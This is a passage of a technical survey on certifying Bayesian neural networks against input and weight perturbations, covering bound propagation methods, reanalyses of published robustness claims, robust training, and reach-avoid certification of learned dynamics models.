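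If the two-weight network has x in [0.9, 1.1], w₁ in [0.8, 1.2] and w₂ in [0.4, 0.6], the values of w₁x at the four corners are 0.72, 0.88, 1.08 and 1.32, so the hidden neuron receives a value in [0.72, 1.32]. ReLU leaves positive values unchanged. Multiplying by w₂ gives a range from 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.288 to 0.6 × 1.32 = 0.792. Every network in this box therefore maps every input in T to an output in [0.288, 0.792]. If outputs of at most 1 are safe, the algorithm keeps the box.

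Checking all four corners is necessary because the intervals can include negative numbers. If W lies in [−1, 2] and z in [3, 4], the smallest product is −1 × 4 = −4, which combines the lowest weight with the highest value.

For classifiers, Wicker and colleagues improve the last step by combining the constraints C with the last layer's weights before multiplying by the hidden neurons' values. Suppose one hidden neuron z in [1, 2] feeds two classes, with a weight in [1.0, 1.2] for the correct class and one in [0.7, 0.9] for the other. If the scores are bounded separately, their intervals are [1.0, 2.4] and [0.7, 1.8], which overlap, so the check fails. But safety depends only on the difference between the scores, which is z times the difference between the weights. The weight difference lies in [0.1, 0.5] and z is at least 1, so the correct class always leads by at least 0.1.

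IBP with uncertain weights has since had other uses. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) applies it to a set containing all the weights that training could produce if up to k training examples were different. Propagating a test input through the network with this whole set of weights at once bounds how much the loss on that input could change.

### Linear bound propagation

IBP bounds are often too loose because IBP treats each neuron's value as if it could vary independently of the others. Suppose a network has two hidden neurons that compute w₁x and w₂x, and it outputs w₁x − w₂x, with x in [0.9, 1.1] and both weights in [0.95, 1.05]. IBP bounds each neuron by [0.855, 1.155] and the output by [−0.3, 0.3]. But the output equals (w₁ − w₂)x, so its absolute value is at most 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11. The IBP range is nearly three times too wide because it combines x = 0.9 in one neuron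 with x = 1.1 in the other, although both neurons receive the same x.

Linear bound propagation (LBP) avoids much of this error by carrying formulas forward instead of numbers. It bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the inputs and the weights, so terms that involve the same x can cancel later. The two obstacles are the activation functions and the products of weights and neuron values, neither of which is linear.

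For the activation, LBP uses two straight lines. If the neuron's total input ζ lies in a known interval, there are coefficients such that

α^L ζ + β^L ≤ s(ζ) ≤ α^U ζ + β^U

throughout that interval, where s is the activation function. Suppose ζ lies in [−1, 3] and the activation is ReLU. The line 0.75ζ + 0.75 joins the two ends of the ReLU curve and stays above it in between, while the line ζ stays below it. If the interval contains only positive numbers, ReLU is already linear and nothing is lost.

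For the product, Wicker and colleagues use inequalities that G. P. McCormick published in 1976 for optimisation problems. They follow from a simple fact about signs. W − W^L and z − z^L are never negative, so their product isn't either. Multiplying out (W − W^L)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 gives

Wz ≥ W^L z + W z^L − W^L z^L.

Starting from (W^U − W)(z − z^L) ≥ 0 gives the upper bound

Wz ≤ W^U z + W z^L − W^U z^L.

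The right-hand sides contain W and z only separately, each multiplied by a known number, so they are linear.

Applied to the two-neuron example, the inequalities give

w₁x ≥ 0.95x + 0.9w₁ − 0.855 and w₂x ≤ 1.05x + 0.9w₂ − 0.945.

Subtracting the second from the first shows that the output is at least

−0.1x + 0.9w₁ − 0.9w₂ + 0.09.

Most of the x has cancelled. The smallest value of this expression is −0.11, at x = 1.1, w₁ = 0.95 and w₂ = 1.05. By symmetry the upper bound is 0.11, so LBP finds the exact range here. On the earlier example with a single path through the network, LBP gives [0.288, 0.792], the same as IBP. Each unknown appears only once in that network, so nothing can cancel and IBP was already exact.

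In a deeper network, LBP substitutes one layer's bounds into the next. After k layers the lower bound for a neuron has the form

μ · x + ν₁ · W₁ + … + ν_k · W_k + λ,

where μ, ν₁ to ν_k and λ are known coefficients and W₁ to W_k stand for the weights of the layers so far. The algorithm builds it up as follows. It first finds the smallest and largest values of the current bounds, which takes only a choice of end point for each variable because the functions are linear. This gives the interval it needs to draw the two lines around the activation. It then inserts the bounds into those lines, applies McCormick's inequalities to the next layer's products, and adds everything up. Wherever a coefficient is negative, it swaps the lower and upper bounds, since multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality.

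For a network with K hidden layers and a largest weight matrix of size n × m, IBP takes time proportional to K·n·m per box, and LBP takes time proportional to K²·n·m. LBP is slower in deep networks because it carries the coefficients of all earlier layers. Both methods take N times as long for N boxes.

Wicker and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that the bound may stay below P_safe no matter how many boxes are drawn, because the propagation overestimates the range of outputs. The single-path network is an exception, since IBP makes no error there and enough boxes would eventually cover all of its safe weights.

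### The mass of a box

For a mean-field Gaussian posterior, Wicker and colleagues write the product formula from the first section with the error function, erf:

∏_j ½ [ erf((μ_j − l_j)/√(2Σ_j)) − erf((μ_j − u_j)/√(2Σ_j)) ],

where weight j has mean μ_j, variance Σ_j and the interval [l_j, u_j]. The two forms agree because Φ(z) = ½(1 + erf(z/√2)). The product takes almost no time to compute, even for a million weights.

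A product of many factors below 1 soon becomes tiny. Batten and colleagues consider the most favourable box of a given width, centred on the posterior mean. With a margin of 3 standard deviations, each weight falls inside its interval with probability 0.9973, so for a network with only 1,000 weights, the box holds less than 0.08 of the posterior mass.

The boxes in the algorithm do worse, because their centres are random draws. For a box to contain a newly drawn network, every weight of the new draw must be within γ standard deviations of the old one. The difference between two independent draws has a standard deviation √2 times as large as a single draw's distance from the mean, so the average mass of a box is (2Φ(γ/√2) − 1)ⁿ for n weights. For 1,000 weights this gives:

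| Weight margin γ | Box centred on the mean | Box around a random draw (average) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.067 | 0.000000000000001 |
| 4 | 0.939 | 0.009 |
| 5 | 0.999 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.98 |

With a margin of 3, it would take around a quadrillion random boxes, all safe and none overlapping, to cover most of the posterior, whereas with a margin of 6, one safe box is nearly enough. In networks with many weights, a good bound therefore depends on finding one large safe box, and drawing thousands of smaller ones hardly helps. In 2023 Wicker and colleagues estimated that the number of boxes needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of hidden neurons. For a fixed margin, that estimate looks far too optimistic, and Batten and colleagues conclude that the number grows exponentially.

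Wide margins don't complicate the product formula, but they make the propagation harder. If every weight has a margin of 6 standard deviations, the box includes networks in which all the weights are off by that much at once, in whichever directions do the most damage. Such networks have practically no chance of occurring, but a single unsafe one disqualifies the box.

### Overlapping boxes

Adding up the masses is valid only if the boxes don't overlap. In the example with three draws, the two kept boxes share the square [0.5, 0.6] × [0.5, 0.6].

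One solution is to cut the boxes into disjoint pieces. Removing one box from another usually leaves a shape that is not a box, but that shape can be divided into at most four boxes in two dimensions, or up to 2n boxes with n weights. Every further overlapping box may cut those pieces again, so the method soon becomes impractical.

Another is inclusion–exclusion. For two boxes A and B,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

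The overlap of two boxes is also a box, so the same product formula gives its mass. In the example, the two boxes together have mass 0.0921 + 0.0921 − 0.0012 = 0.183. For M boxes, the full formula also includes the overlaps of three boxes, four boxes and so on, up to 2^M − 1 terms in total.

In 2023 Wicker and colleagues proposed stopping early, using the Bonferroni inequalities. Let S₁ be the sum of the masses of all boxes, S₂ the sum over all overlaps of two boxes, S₃ the sum over all overlaps of three, and so on. Then the mass of the union is at least S₁ − S₂, and at least S₁ − S₂ + S₃ − S₄. Stopping after an even number of terms always gives a lower bound, and stopping after an odd number gives an upper bound. (The formula printed in the 2023 paper has its signs reversed.)

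If the boxes overlap heavily, this bound is valid but useless. Ten copies of the same box with mass 0.5 give S₁ = 5 and S₂ = 45 × 0.5 = 22.5, so the lower bound is −17.5. Dropping any box that overlaps one already kept, or reporting only the mass of the largest box, is then better.

The hull of two overlapping boxes, the smallest box that contains both, can replace them only if it passes the propagation check itself. In the example, the hull is [−0.4, 1.5] × [−0.4, 1.5], which holds 0.346 of the mass, almost twice as much as the boxes themselves. It also contains the weights (1.4, 1.4), which lie in neither box and which no check has covered. The network with these weights is unsafe, since its largest output is 1.96.

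The 2020 paper describes the algorithm as merging overlapping boxes "iteratively over each dimension" but doesn't define the result. The guarantee holds only if merging adds no new weights, and the error in the released code has a closely related cause.

### Correlated and sampled posteriors

The safety check doesn't involve the posterior, so a box that is safe for one posterior is safe for any other. Only the choice of boxes and the calculation of their mass have to change for a new posterior.

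If the posterior is a Gaussian with correlated weights, the mass of a box is no longer a product of per-weight probabilities. Wicker and colleagues suggest estimating it by Monte Carlo, drawing many weight vectors and counting how many land in a kept box. Overlapping boxes are not double-counted, since each draw counts once however many boxes contain it. But the count has a sampling error, so the bound becomes statistical, like those of 2019.

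They also suggest reusing these draws as the centres of the boxes. Every kept box contains its own centre, so the count would include every draw whose box passed the check, however small the boxes were. The result would still be a valid estimate of a lower bound on P_safe, because all the counted draws are safe networks. But this is essentially the 2019 method, and the boxes add almost nothing.

The bound stays certified however the weights are correlated, because the probability that at least one weight falls outside its interval is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. For a box centred on the mean with 1,000 weights and a margin of 4, those probabilities add up to 0.063, so the box holds at least 0.937 of the mass. If the weights are independent, the exact figure is 0.939, so the bound is only slightly loose when the margin is wide.

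The 2023 method checks each sampled network separately when the posterior is a list of samples, such as HMC produces. This is equivalent to setting the margin to zero. Each box shrinks to a single point, so the boxes of different samples can't overlap. A wider box would gain mass only if it contained other samples from the list, which is unlikely with thousands of weights.

The resulting bound is certain but covers only the listed samples. A network halfway between two safe samples has probability zero under this posterior, and the certificate doesn't apply to it. Extending the bound to the distribution that HMC was sampling from requires the statistical arguments of the previous section, which have a small chance of error.

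### A curve and a collision-avoidance system

Wicker and colleagues first tested the method on the curve y = x³. They trained a BNN with 128 hidden neurons and used LBP to check many small specifications along the curve. The input intervals extended 0.1 or 0.25 to either side of a point, and the allowed outputs extended 2 or 6 above and below. The bounds were highest where the BNN's predictions were flat and fell as the input intervals widened. The paper says that they also fell as the allowed range of outputs widened, but this must be a slip, because enlarging the safe set cannot make a safe network unsafe. In further tests on one specification, the bound rose with more draws and, within the range they tried, with wider margins. LBP always gave a slightly higher bound than IBP in these tests.

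The next test used a vertical collision avoidance system (VCAS), which advises a pilot whether to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The network takes four numbers that describe the encounter, scores nine possible advisories, and outputs the highest-scoring one. Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on about 5 million examples in which the previous advisory had been "clear of conflict". Its test accuracy was 91%.

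They checked four properties. Two require the BNN to advise descending, or climbing, at 1,500 feet per minute or more throughout a region where that is the right advice. The other two require it never to give that advice in a region where it would be wrong. The published results were:

| Property | Boxes tried | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always advise descending | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
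| Always advise climbing | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| Never advise descending | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| Never advise climbing | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

The times are still informative, because the error in the code affected only the final probability. IBP took about 13 milliseconds per box and LBP about 70. With a single hidden layer, K² equals K, so the difference comes from the extra work LBP does within each layer. The gap should widen in deeper networks.

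The probabilities are much less trustworthy. Batten and colleagues recomputed the results for handwritten digits but not these. With roughly 7,000 weights, a box around a random draw needs a margin of more than 6 standard deviations to hold 0.97 of the mass on average. A few safe boxes that wide would have been enough, while 10,500 much narrower ones could not have come close to 0.97. The small advantage of LBP over IBP agrees with the theory, but its size is uncertain for the same reason.

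For the two "always" properties, T didn't fit the standard form because it consisted of three separate boxes of inputs. Wicker and colleagues bounded P_safe on each box, then added up the possible failures to get a bound for all three. If each bound were 0.99, at most 0.01 of the posterior could fail on each box, so P_safe for all three together would be at least 0.97.

"Never advise descending" is awkward for a different reason. It holds if any one of the other eight advisories scores higher than descending, whereas the linear constraints that define S must all hold at once. One solution is to prove that a particular advisory, such as climbing, always outscores descending. This condition is stricter than necessary, so the result is still a valid lower bound.

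### Handwritten digits

The largest networks in the 2020 experiments classified MNIST digits. For each test image, T contained every image in which no pixel differed from the original by more than ε, and S required the class that the BNN had predicted for the original. A digit that the BNN consistently misclassifies therefore counts as safe, because P_safe here measures how stable the prediction is, regardless of whether it is correct.

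Wicker and colleagues used IBP and reported bounds above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, for a BNN with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. They also estimated P_safe by sampling 500 networks from each posterior. For two layers of 512 neurons, their average bound was within 5% of that estimate. They say in their abstract that the approach can certify BNNs with millions of parameters. The largest network that Batten and colleagues retested has two layers of 1,024 neurons and about 1.9 million weights, and the corrected code certified nothing for it.

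Even if these numbers had been right, the specifications would still have been undemanding. For the networks with two hidden layers, ε was 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one grey level in an ordinary 256-level image file is about 0.004, so the input region for each digit contained no other image that such a file could store. For the networks with one hidden layer, ε was a more realistic 0.025, or about six grey levels.

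The posteriors were also extremely narrow. Batten and colleagues report standard deviations of about 0.00001 for the weights of these networks, so all the networks in each posterior are nearly identical. This makes propagation much easier. Suppose a neuron receives 512 inputs with values up to 1 and the weight margin is 3 standard deviations. With standard deviations of 0.00001, the neuron's total input can shift by at most about 0.015. With standard deviations of 0.001, which Batten and colleagues used for two networks of their own, it can shift by about 1.5, and the intervals grow further with every layer. The method therefore works best on BNNs that barely differ from ordinary networks, although BNNs are meant to represent uncertainty about the weights.

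## 2020–2025: whether Bayesian networks are robust by nature, and training them to be certifiable

Interest in certifying BNNs grew partly from a belief that they naturally resist adversarial examples. In 2020, several of the researchers who produced the first certified bound published a mathematical argument for this belief. Later attacks on real BNNs undermined the claim that they are robust in practice, and in 2021 the same group turned to training BNNs for robustness.

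### Why averaging might protect a BNN

Most attacks use the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient shows how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step,

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x)),

which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and never strays more than ε from the original image. To attack a BNN, one can average the gradient over networks drawn from the posterior.

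Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, argued that this average is zero if the network is infinitely wide and fully trained on unlimited data, the prior is uninformative, and the data lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the input space. Images plausibly come close to meeting the last condition, since most combinations of 784 pixel values look like noise and very few look like digits.

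The argument starts from a network trained under these conditions, which has zero loss everywhere on the surface, so the loss has no slope along it. The training data don't determine what the network should do off the surface. For any network whose loss slopes one way in a direction off the surface, another fits all the data equally well and has the opposite slope. Under an uninformative prior the two networks are equally probable, so their gradients cancel.

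The last step had a gap, because the fact that each network has a mirror image doesn't prove that networks with opposite slopes have equal total probability. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2025) calls the 2020 cancellation result a conjecture and proves it under the stricter assumption that the surface is flat. The proof uses the fact that an infinitely wide BNN with independent normal priors becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose average has an explicit formula. The prior is symmetric about a flat surface, and data on the surface don't break that symmetry. The averaged function is therefore symmetric too, so its slope at the surface is zero in any direction at right angles to it. This holds for any amount of data, but the slope along the surface vanishes only if the loss is small everywhere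 on it.

A linear model with two weights shows what this does and doesn't guarantee. Let f(x₁, x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, give both weights standard normal priors, and suppose that x₂ = 0 in every training example. The data then contain no information about w₂, so its posterior is still standard normal. Because that posterior has mean zero, an attacker can't move the averaged prediction by changing x₂.

The individual networks are much less stable. Suppose that the data have determined w₁ almost exactly, that T fixes x₁ and lets x₂ range from −0.5 to 0.5, and that S contains the outputs within 0.1 of the averaged prediction. A network is safe only if w₂ is between −0.2 and 0.2, so P_safe is about 0.16. Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge that the gradients of the sampled networks do not vanish and that the protection exists only on average. So even in the ideal case, the theorem doesn't imply a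 high P_safe.

It also concerns only the slope at points on the surface. In a nonlinear model, the averaged prediction can be flat at an image and change steeply a short distance away, so an attack that begins with a small random step off the surface may find a gradient to follow. FGSM might not need that step in a real, finite network, since it uses only the sign of each gradient component and works just as well with tiny gradients. Both papers mention this problem with FGSM, which is why both include tests on real networks.

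### Experiments in favour

Carbone and colleagues trained BNNs on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The averaged gradients shrank as they included more sampled networks and settled near zero at about 100. They then attacked 500 images with ε = 0.1, and compared the gradient attacks with random noise that moved each pixel up or down by the same amount. The share of images classified correctly afterwards was:

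| BNN | Random noise | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 0.850 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| MNIST, variational inference | 0.956 | 0.936 | 0.938 |
| Fashion-MNIST, HMC | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.826 |
| Fashion-MNIST, variational inference | 0.744 | 0.834 | 0.916 |

Random noise fooled the HMC network on 15% of the digits, while PGD, which is supposed to search for the worst change, fooled it on only 3%. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients make the attacks ineffective, but it also shows that the attacks missed adversarial examples. The worst-case accuracy can't be above 0.85, and a better search might show that it is far lower.

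They also compared more than a thousand networks. The more accurate ordinary networks tended to be easier to fool, but among BNNs trained with HMC, accuracy and resistance to FGSM attacks rose together. This relationship was weaker and partly reversed among BNNs trained with variational inference.

Bortolussi and colleagues added a test in which the surface is known exactly, a line in the plane. According to the preprint of their article, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), the average slope at right angles to the line with 512 hidden neurons was between 0.013 and 0.048 for HMC, depending on the assumed noise in the data, and 0.123 for an ordinary network. Wider networks generally had smaller slopes, as the theory predicts, and this was true of ordinary networks too.

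Their image experiments included ordinary networks for comparison, with ε = 0.1 for MNIST and 0.05 for Fashion-MNIST:

| Training method | MNIST accuracy | Withstood PGD | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Withstood PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.984 | 0.334 | 0.891 | 0.410 |
| Variational inference | 0.974 | 0.508 | 0.862 | 0.581 |
| HMC | 0.914 | 0.864 | 0.828 | 0.639 |

HMC looks far more robust but is somewhat less accurate. BNNs also did better against ZOO, an attack that needs no access to gradients. However, ZOO estimates the gradient by querying the network at nearby points, so it can also fail in a flat region.

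### "Attacking Bayes"

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) examined the public code behind several claims that Bayesian networks are naturally robust. They found three problems in the code of Carbone, Bortolussi and colleagues, all of which weakened the attacks.

The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, but an attack on a BNN should use the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class, so its gradient contains the factor 1/p. If one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.001, averaging the gradients gives the second network 900 times as much weight as the first, even though the second is already wrong and the attacker needs to fool the first. The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss weights the two networks equally.

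The code also applied the softmax function twice. A BNN outputs averaged probabilities, but standard attack software takes raw scores and converts them to probabilities itself. With ten classes, the second conversion turns a prediction of 100% into 23%, which badly distorts the loss used by the attack. Finally, some raw scores were so large that numerical overflow made the gradient exactly zero for many images.

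After Feng and colleagues fixed these errors, the HMC network's accuracy under PGD on MNIST was 2.2%, compared with the published 97%. The variational inference network's accuracy was 0.07%, compared with 93.8%. These comparisons exaggerate the effect of the errors, because the new test used ε = 0.3 and the original used 0.1.

Feng and colleagues also trained their own BNNs by four methods. The fourth, function-space variational inference, applies the variational approach to the functions that the networks compute instead of to their weights. PGD took 40 steps and drew 10 networks from the posterior at each step. The attacker knew the whole posterior but not which networks the BNN would draw for its final answer, an average over 100 samples. These are the percentages of images still classified correctly:

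| Training method | MNIST (ε = 0.3) | Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.1) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.57 | 6.73 | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.52 | 5.37 | 4.23 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 0.64 | 5.50 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational inference | 0.60 | 5.45 | 5.18 |
| Ordinary training | 1.10 | 8.02 | 4.74 |

All of these networks were over 92% accurate without an attack. Under attack, every one did worse than the 10% expected from random guessing, and the BNNs had no advantage over ordinary networks. With smaller ε, the results depended heavily on random seeds and training settings, but the BNNs still showed no marked advantage.

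A BNN might still be useful if its uncertainty revealed attacks. Feng and colleagues tested this on mixtures of clean and attacked images, letting the BNN reject the images it was least certain about. Their score averages accuracy over all rejection rates. If every clean image is classified correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a random detector scores 50 and a perfect one 87.5. Against an attack that first causes a misclassification and then lowers the BNN's uncertainty, the three variational and dropout methods scored between 17 and 28 on MNIST, so they mostly rejected clean images and kept attacked ones. HMC did better than random on MNIST, scoring 60, but worse than random on Fashion-MNIST, scoring 41.

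These results are stronger evidence than the earlier ones, because a successful attack proves that a BNN is vulnerable, while a failed one doesn't prove that it is safe. Feng and colleagues dispute that the theorem explains the published experiments, but not the theorem itself. Their HMC network had about 100,000 weights, so they leave open how larger BNNs would behave with equally accurate inference. Still, the experiments so far give no reason to rely on natural robustness.

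### Putting the worst case into the likelihood

In *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, Wicker, Chen and colleagues (2021), from the group that proved the theorem, point out that nobody can check its assumptions in practice and that attacks had already fooled BNNs with approximate posteriors. They therefore changed the training so that the posterior favours provably robust networks.

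For a training input x with correct label y, Wicker and colleagues replace the ordinary likelihood, σ_y(f_w(x)), with

λ · σ_y(f_w(x)) + (1 − λ) · min σ_y(f_w(x′)),

where σ_y is the softmax probability of class y and the minimum covers every x′ within a distance η of x. The mixing parameter λ sets the balance between accuracy on the original input and robustness around it. λ = 1 gives ordinary training, and λ = 0 counts only the worst case. The main experiments used λ = 0.25.

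Suppose network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on a training image but only 0.30 at the worst nearby point, while network B gives it 0.90 and 0.80. Under ordinary training, A has the slightly higher likelihood. With λ = 0.25, the robust likelihoods are 0.46 for A and 0.83 for B, so this one image multiplies the odds in favour of B by about 1.8.

Computing the minimum exactly is too hard, so training uses a lower bound from interval bound propagation (IBP). At each step, the algorithm draws one weight vector and propagates the region around each training image through that network. It then takes the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible scores for the others, and applies softmax to them. Since the weights are fixed, this is simpler than propagating a box of weights. The bound is differentiable, so it works with both variational inference and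 HMC.

An attack could estimate the minimum instead, but training would then reward networks whose worst point the attack missed. IBP avoids this because it can only underestimate a network's robustness.

### Gains and costs

Wicker and colleagues compared ordinary training with training that uses PGD to estimate the worst case and training that uses IBP to bound it. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which they could prove that the BNN's answer is correct everywhere within ε of the image. On MNIST with ε = 0.1, this was zero after ordinary training for all five inference methods they tried. After PGD training, the BNNs withstood PGD attacks on about 80% of images, but certified robust accuracy was still zero. IBP training raised it to 75%, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

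The best certified figures were 73% on Fashion-MNIST with ε = 0.1 and about 50% on CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255. IBP training also roughly doubled the average distance within which the researchers could certify an image, and generally made the BNNs less certain about unfamiliar kinds of images. PGD training was more useful on Fashion-MNIST, where it considerably raised the figure certified with LBP.

The CIFAR-10 result is modest, since ε = 1/255 is a single grey level and the small networks were only about 60% accurate to begin with. IBP training also made them less certain about ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The method needs careful tuning. Training against changes much larger than the target ε could worsen the result, and lowering λ from 0.75 to 0.25 raised the certified accuracy of one variational method by about 50 percentage points.

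These certificates apply to the averaged prediction of a fixed list of sampled networks, so they do not bound P_safe. The training should still help with P_safe, because it moves the posterior towards weights whose networks each pass an IBP check. The same group later found that it could certify a traffic-sign BNN only after robust training.

Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in this paper's attack code too. With these errors, the measured robust accuracy of an HMC network on Fashion-MNIST was 40%, while Feng and colleagues would expect about 6%. The errors don't affect the certified figures, because those are calculated without an attack. The comparison with PGD training is less reliable, because faulty attacks may have weakened that training.

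They also object that the method only looks like Bayesian inference, because the altered objective no longer approximates the posterior of the original model. Wicker and colleagues regard the robust likelihood as a legitimate model, but its values for the different labels generally don't add up to 1. If a network's probability for class A ranges from 0.4 to 0.9 around an input with two classes, the worst cases are 0.4 for A and 0.1 for B, which add up to only 0.5. It is probably better to call the result a generalised posterior, which uses a chosen loss in place of a likelihood. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) explicitly uses a generalised posterior for simpler models, and derives guarantees for their performance on new data with and without attacks. The robustness certificates of 2021 remain valid either way, but a BNN's uncertainty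 estimates are harder to interpret if its distribution isn't a true posterior.

### The choice of prior

The prior matters most in directions where the data provide no information. In the linear model above, the posterior of w₂ is its prior. Reducing that prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1 raises P_safe from 0.16 to 0.95. But if w₁ has the same narrow prior and its true value is 3, the model will fit poorly unless there are a lot of data.

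Blaas and Roberts found this trade-off in real BNNs in 2021, as Feng and colleagues report. Narrow priors limited how fast the network's output could change, which made it more robust but unable to fit the data. Wide priors let it fit the data but made it less robust. This is in tension with the 2020 theorem, which requires an uninformative prior. Wide priors may help opposite slopes cancel in the average, but they also make the individual slopes steeper, which tends to lower P_safe.

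A prior that treats weights unequally might ease the trade-off. Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, give each neuron a variance budget that its incoming weights must share:

w_jk ~ N(0, τ² λ_j² ξ_jk), with ξ_j1 + … + ξ_jp = 1.

Here τ sets the overall scale for a layer, λ_j sets the total for neuron j, and ξ_jk is the share of that total given to the neuron's k-th incoming weight. This λ_j is unrelated to the mixing parameter. The shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, which can favour very uneven splits, with a few large weights and most close to zero. In the linear model, such a prior could let w₁ be large while keeping w₂ small.

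Arnstad and colleagues report that their BNNs were robust under adversarial attacks and predicted competitively with far fewer effective weights. The benefits were clearest with moderately small datasets and correlated inputs. Resistance to attacks is again not a certificate, and this prior makes certification harder in one respect, because weights that share a budget are not independent. The product formula for the mass of a weight box therefore applies only if a mean-field approximation replaces the posterior.

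## 2021–2024: certifying plans made with a learned Bayesian model of a system

A bound on P_safe covers a single prediction, but a robot planning a route must make many in a row. It predicts where each action will take it, then starts the next prediction from there. If a BNN makes these predictions, its uncertainty affects every step.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the weight-box method of 2020 to such chains of predictions. Largely the same text forms the core of a longer journal article by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), *Probabilistic reach-avoid for Bayesian neural networks*, which adds new ways of choosing actions and more experiments. In both, the BNN models how the system moves, and a separate controller with no randomness of its own picks the actions. (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues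 (2021), in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, treat the opposite case, where the BNN is the controller.)

A BNN's uncertainty estimates are useful here because a robot learns its model from limited experience, and a controller that relies on overconfident early predictions may explore unsafely.

### The reach-avoid probability

Let x_k be the state of the system at step k, for example its position and velocity. The model is

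x_k = f_w(x_(k−1), u_(k−1)) + v_k, with u_k = π_k(x_k),

where u is the action, π is the controller and v is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ in each of the n state dimensions. G is the goal region and S is the safe region outside the goal. All other states are unsafe.

The reach-avoid probability is the probability that the system enters G within N steps and stays in S until then:

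P_reach = Prob( x_k ∈ G for some k ≤ N, and x_j ∈ S for every j < k ).

A trajectory can therefore fail in two ways, by entering an unsafe state or by running out of time.

### Working backwards from the goal

Predicting forwards is awkward because after one step the state is a random variable with no simple formula, and the BNN then has to take that whole distribution as its input. Wicker and colleagues start at the end instead. Let V_k(x) be the probability of success from state x at step k. At the last step, V_N(x) is 1 if x is in G and 0 otherwise. At earlier steps it is still 1 in G and 0 in unsafe states. For x in S, it is the average of the next step's values:

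V_k(x) = ∫ V_(k+1)(x′) p(x′ | x, π_k(x)) dx′.

Here p is the distribution of the next state, which combines the posterior over weights with the noise. Repeating the calculation backward to step 0 gives P_reach for every starting state.

Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a BNN, so the method divides S and G into cells and computes one number per cell, K_k(q), that is never higher than V_k(x) anywhere in cell q. It starts with 1 for goal cells and 0 for the rest. To get the value of a safe cell q one step earlier, it picks a threshold v and looks for weights that send the whole cell into cells already worth at least v. Call that set of weights H. Then

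K_k(q) = v · ηⁿ · Prob(w ∈ H).

The factor ηⁿ accounts for the noise. Normally distributed noise is unbounded, so no weights could keep the system in the right cells for every possible noise value. The method therefore considers only noise within ±ε in each dimension, where ε is set so that the noise in a dimension stays in this range with probability η, and counts anything larger as failure. In the experiments η was 0.99, which makes ε about 2.6σ. The noise is independent of the weights, so the probabilities multiply.

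Finding H is the same problem as in 2020, with the cell as the input region and the cells worth at least v as the safe set, so the same weight-box algorithm gives a lower bound on the probability of H. If the controller is a neural network, ordinary interval propagation first bounds its actions over the cell. The algorithm propagates each weight box to get a box of possible next states, which it widens by ε on every side to allow for noise. It keeps the weight box if every cell the widened box touches is worth at least v.

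Any threshold gives a valid result. With a higher threshold, each successful network counts for more, but fewer boxes qualify. Wicker and colleagues use the highest next-step value among the cells near q. The general version of the method uses several value levels, so networks that lead to cells with middling values still count.

### Three cells and two steps

In an invented example, a vehicle's position x changes at each step according to x′ = x + w + v, where w is the model's only weight and v is noise. The posterior for w is normal with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25, and v stays within ±0.1 with probability 0.99. Cell A runs from 0 to 1, cell B from 1 to 2, and the goal G from 2 to 4. Everything else is unsafe, so the vehicle can fail by overshooting G. It has two steps to reach G.

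With one step left, a vehicle in B must land in G. The lowest landing point comes from starting at 1 with noise of −0.1, so w must be at least 1.1. The highest comes from starting at 2 with noise of +0.1, so w can be at most 1.9. The posterior probability of that interval is 0.8904, so the bound for B is 1 × 0.99 × 0.8904 = 0.8815. From A, w would have to be between 2.1 and 2.9, which is very unlikely.

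With two steps left, a vehicle in A only has to reach B or G, where the bound is now at least 0.8815. This requires w to be between 1.1 and 2.9, an interval that contains 0.9452 of the posterior probability. The bound for A is therefore 0.8815 × 0.99 × 0.9452 = 0.8249.

| Cell | No steps left | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.8249 |
| B | 0 | 0.8815 | 0.8815 |
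| G | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second step doesn't raise the bound for B because a threshold of 1 excludes vehicles that stay in B and try again. Counting them with a weight of 0.8815 raises the bound to 0.929.

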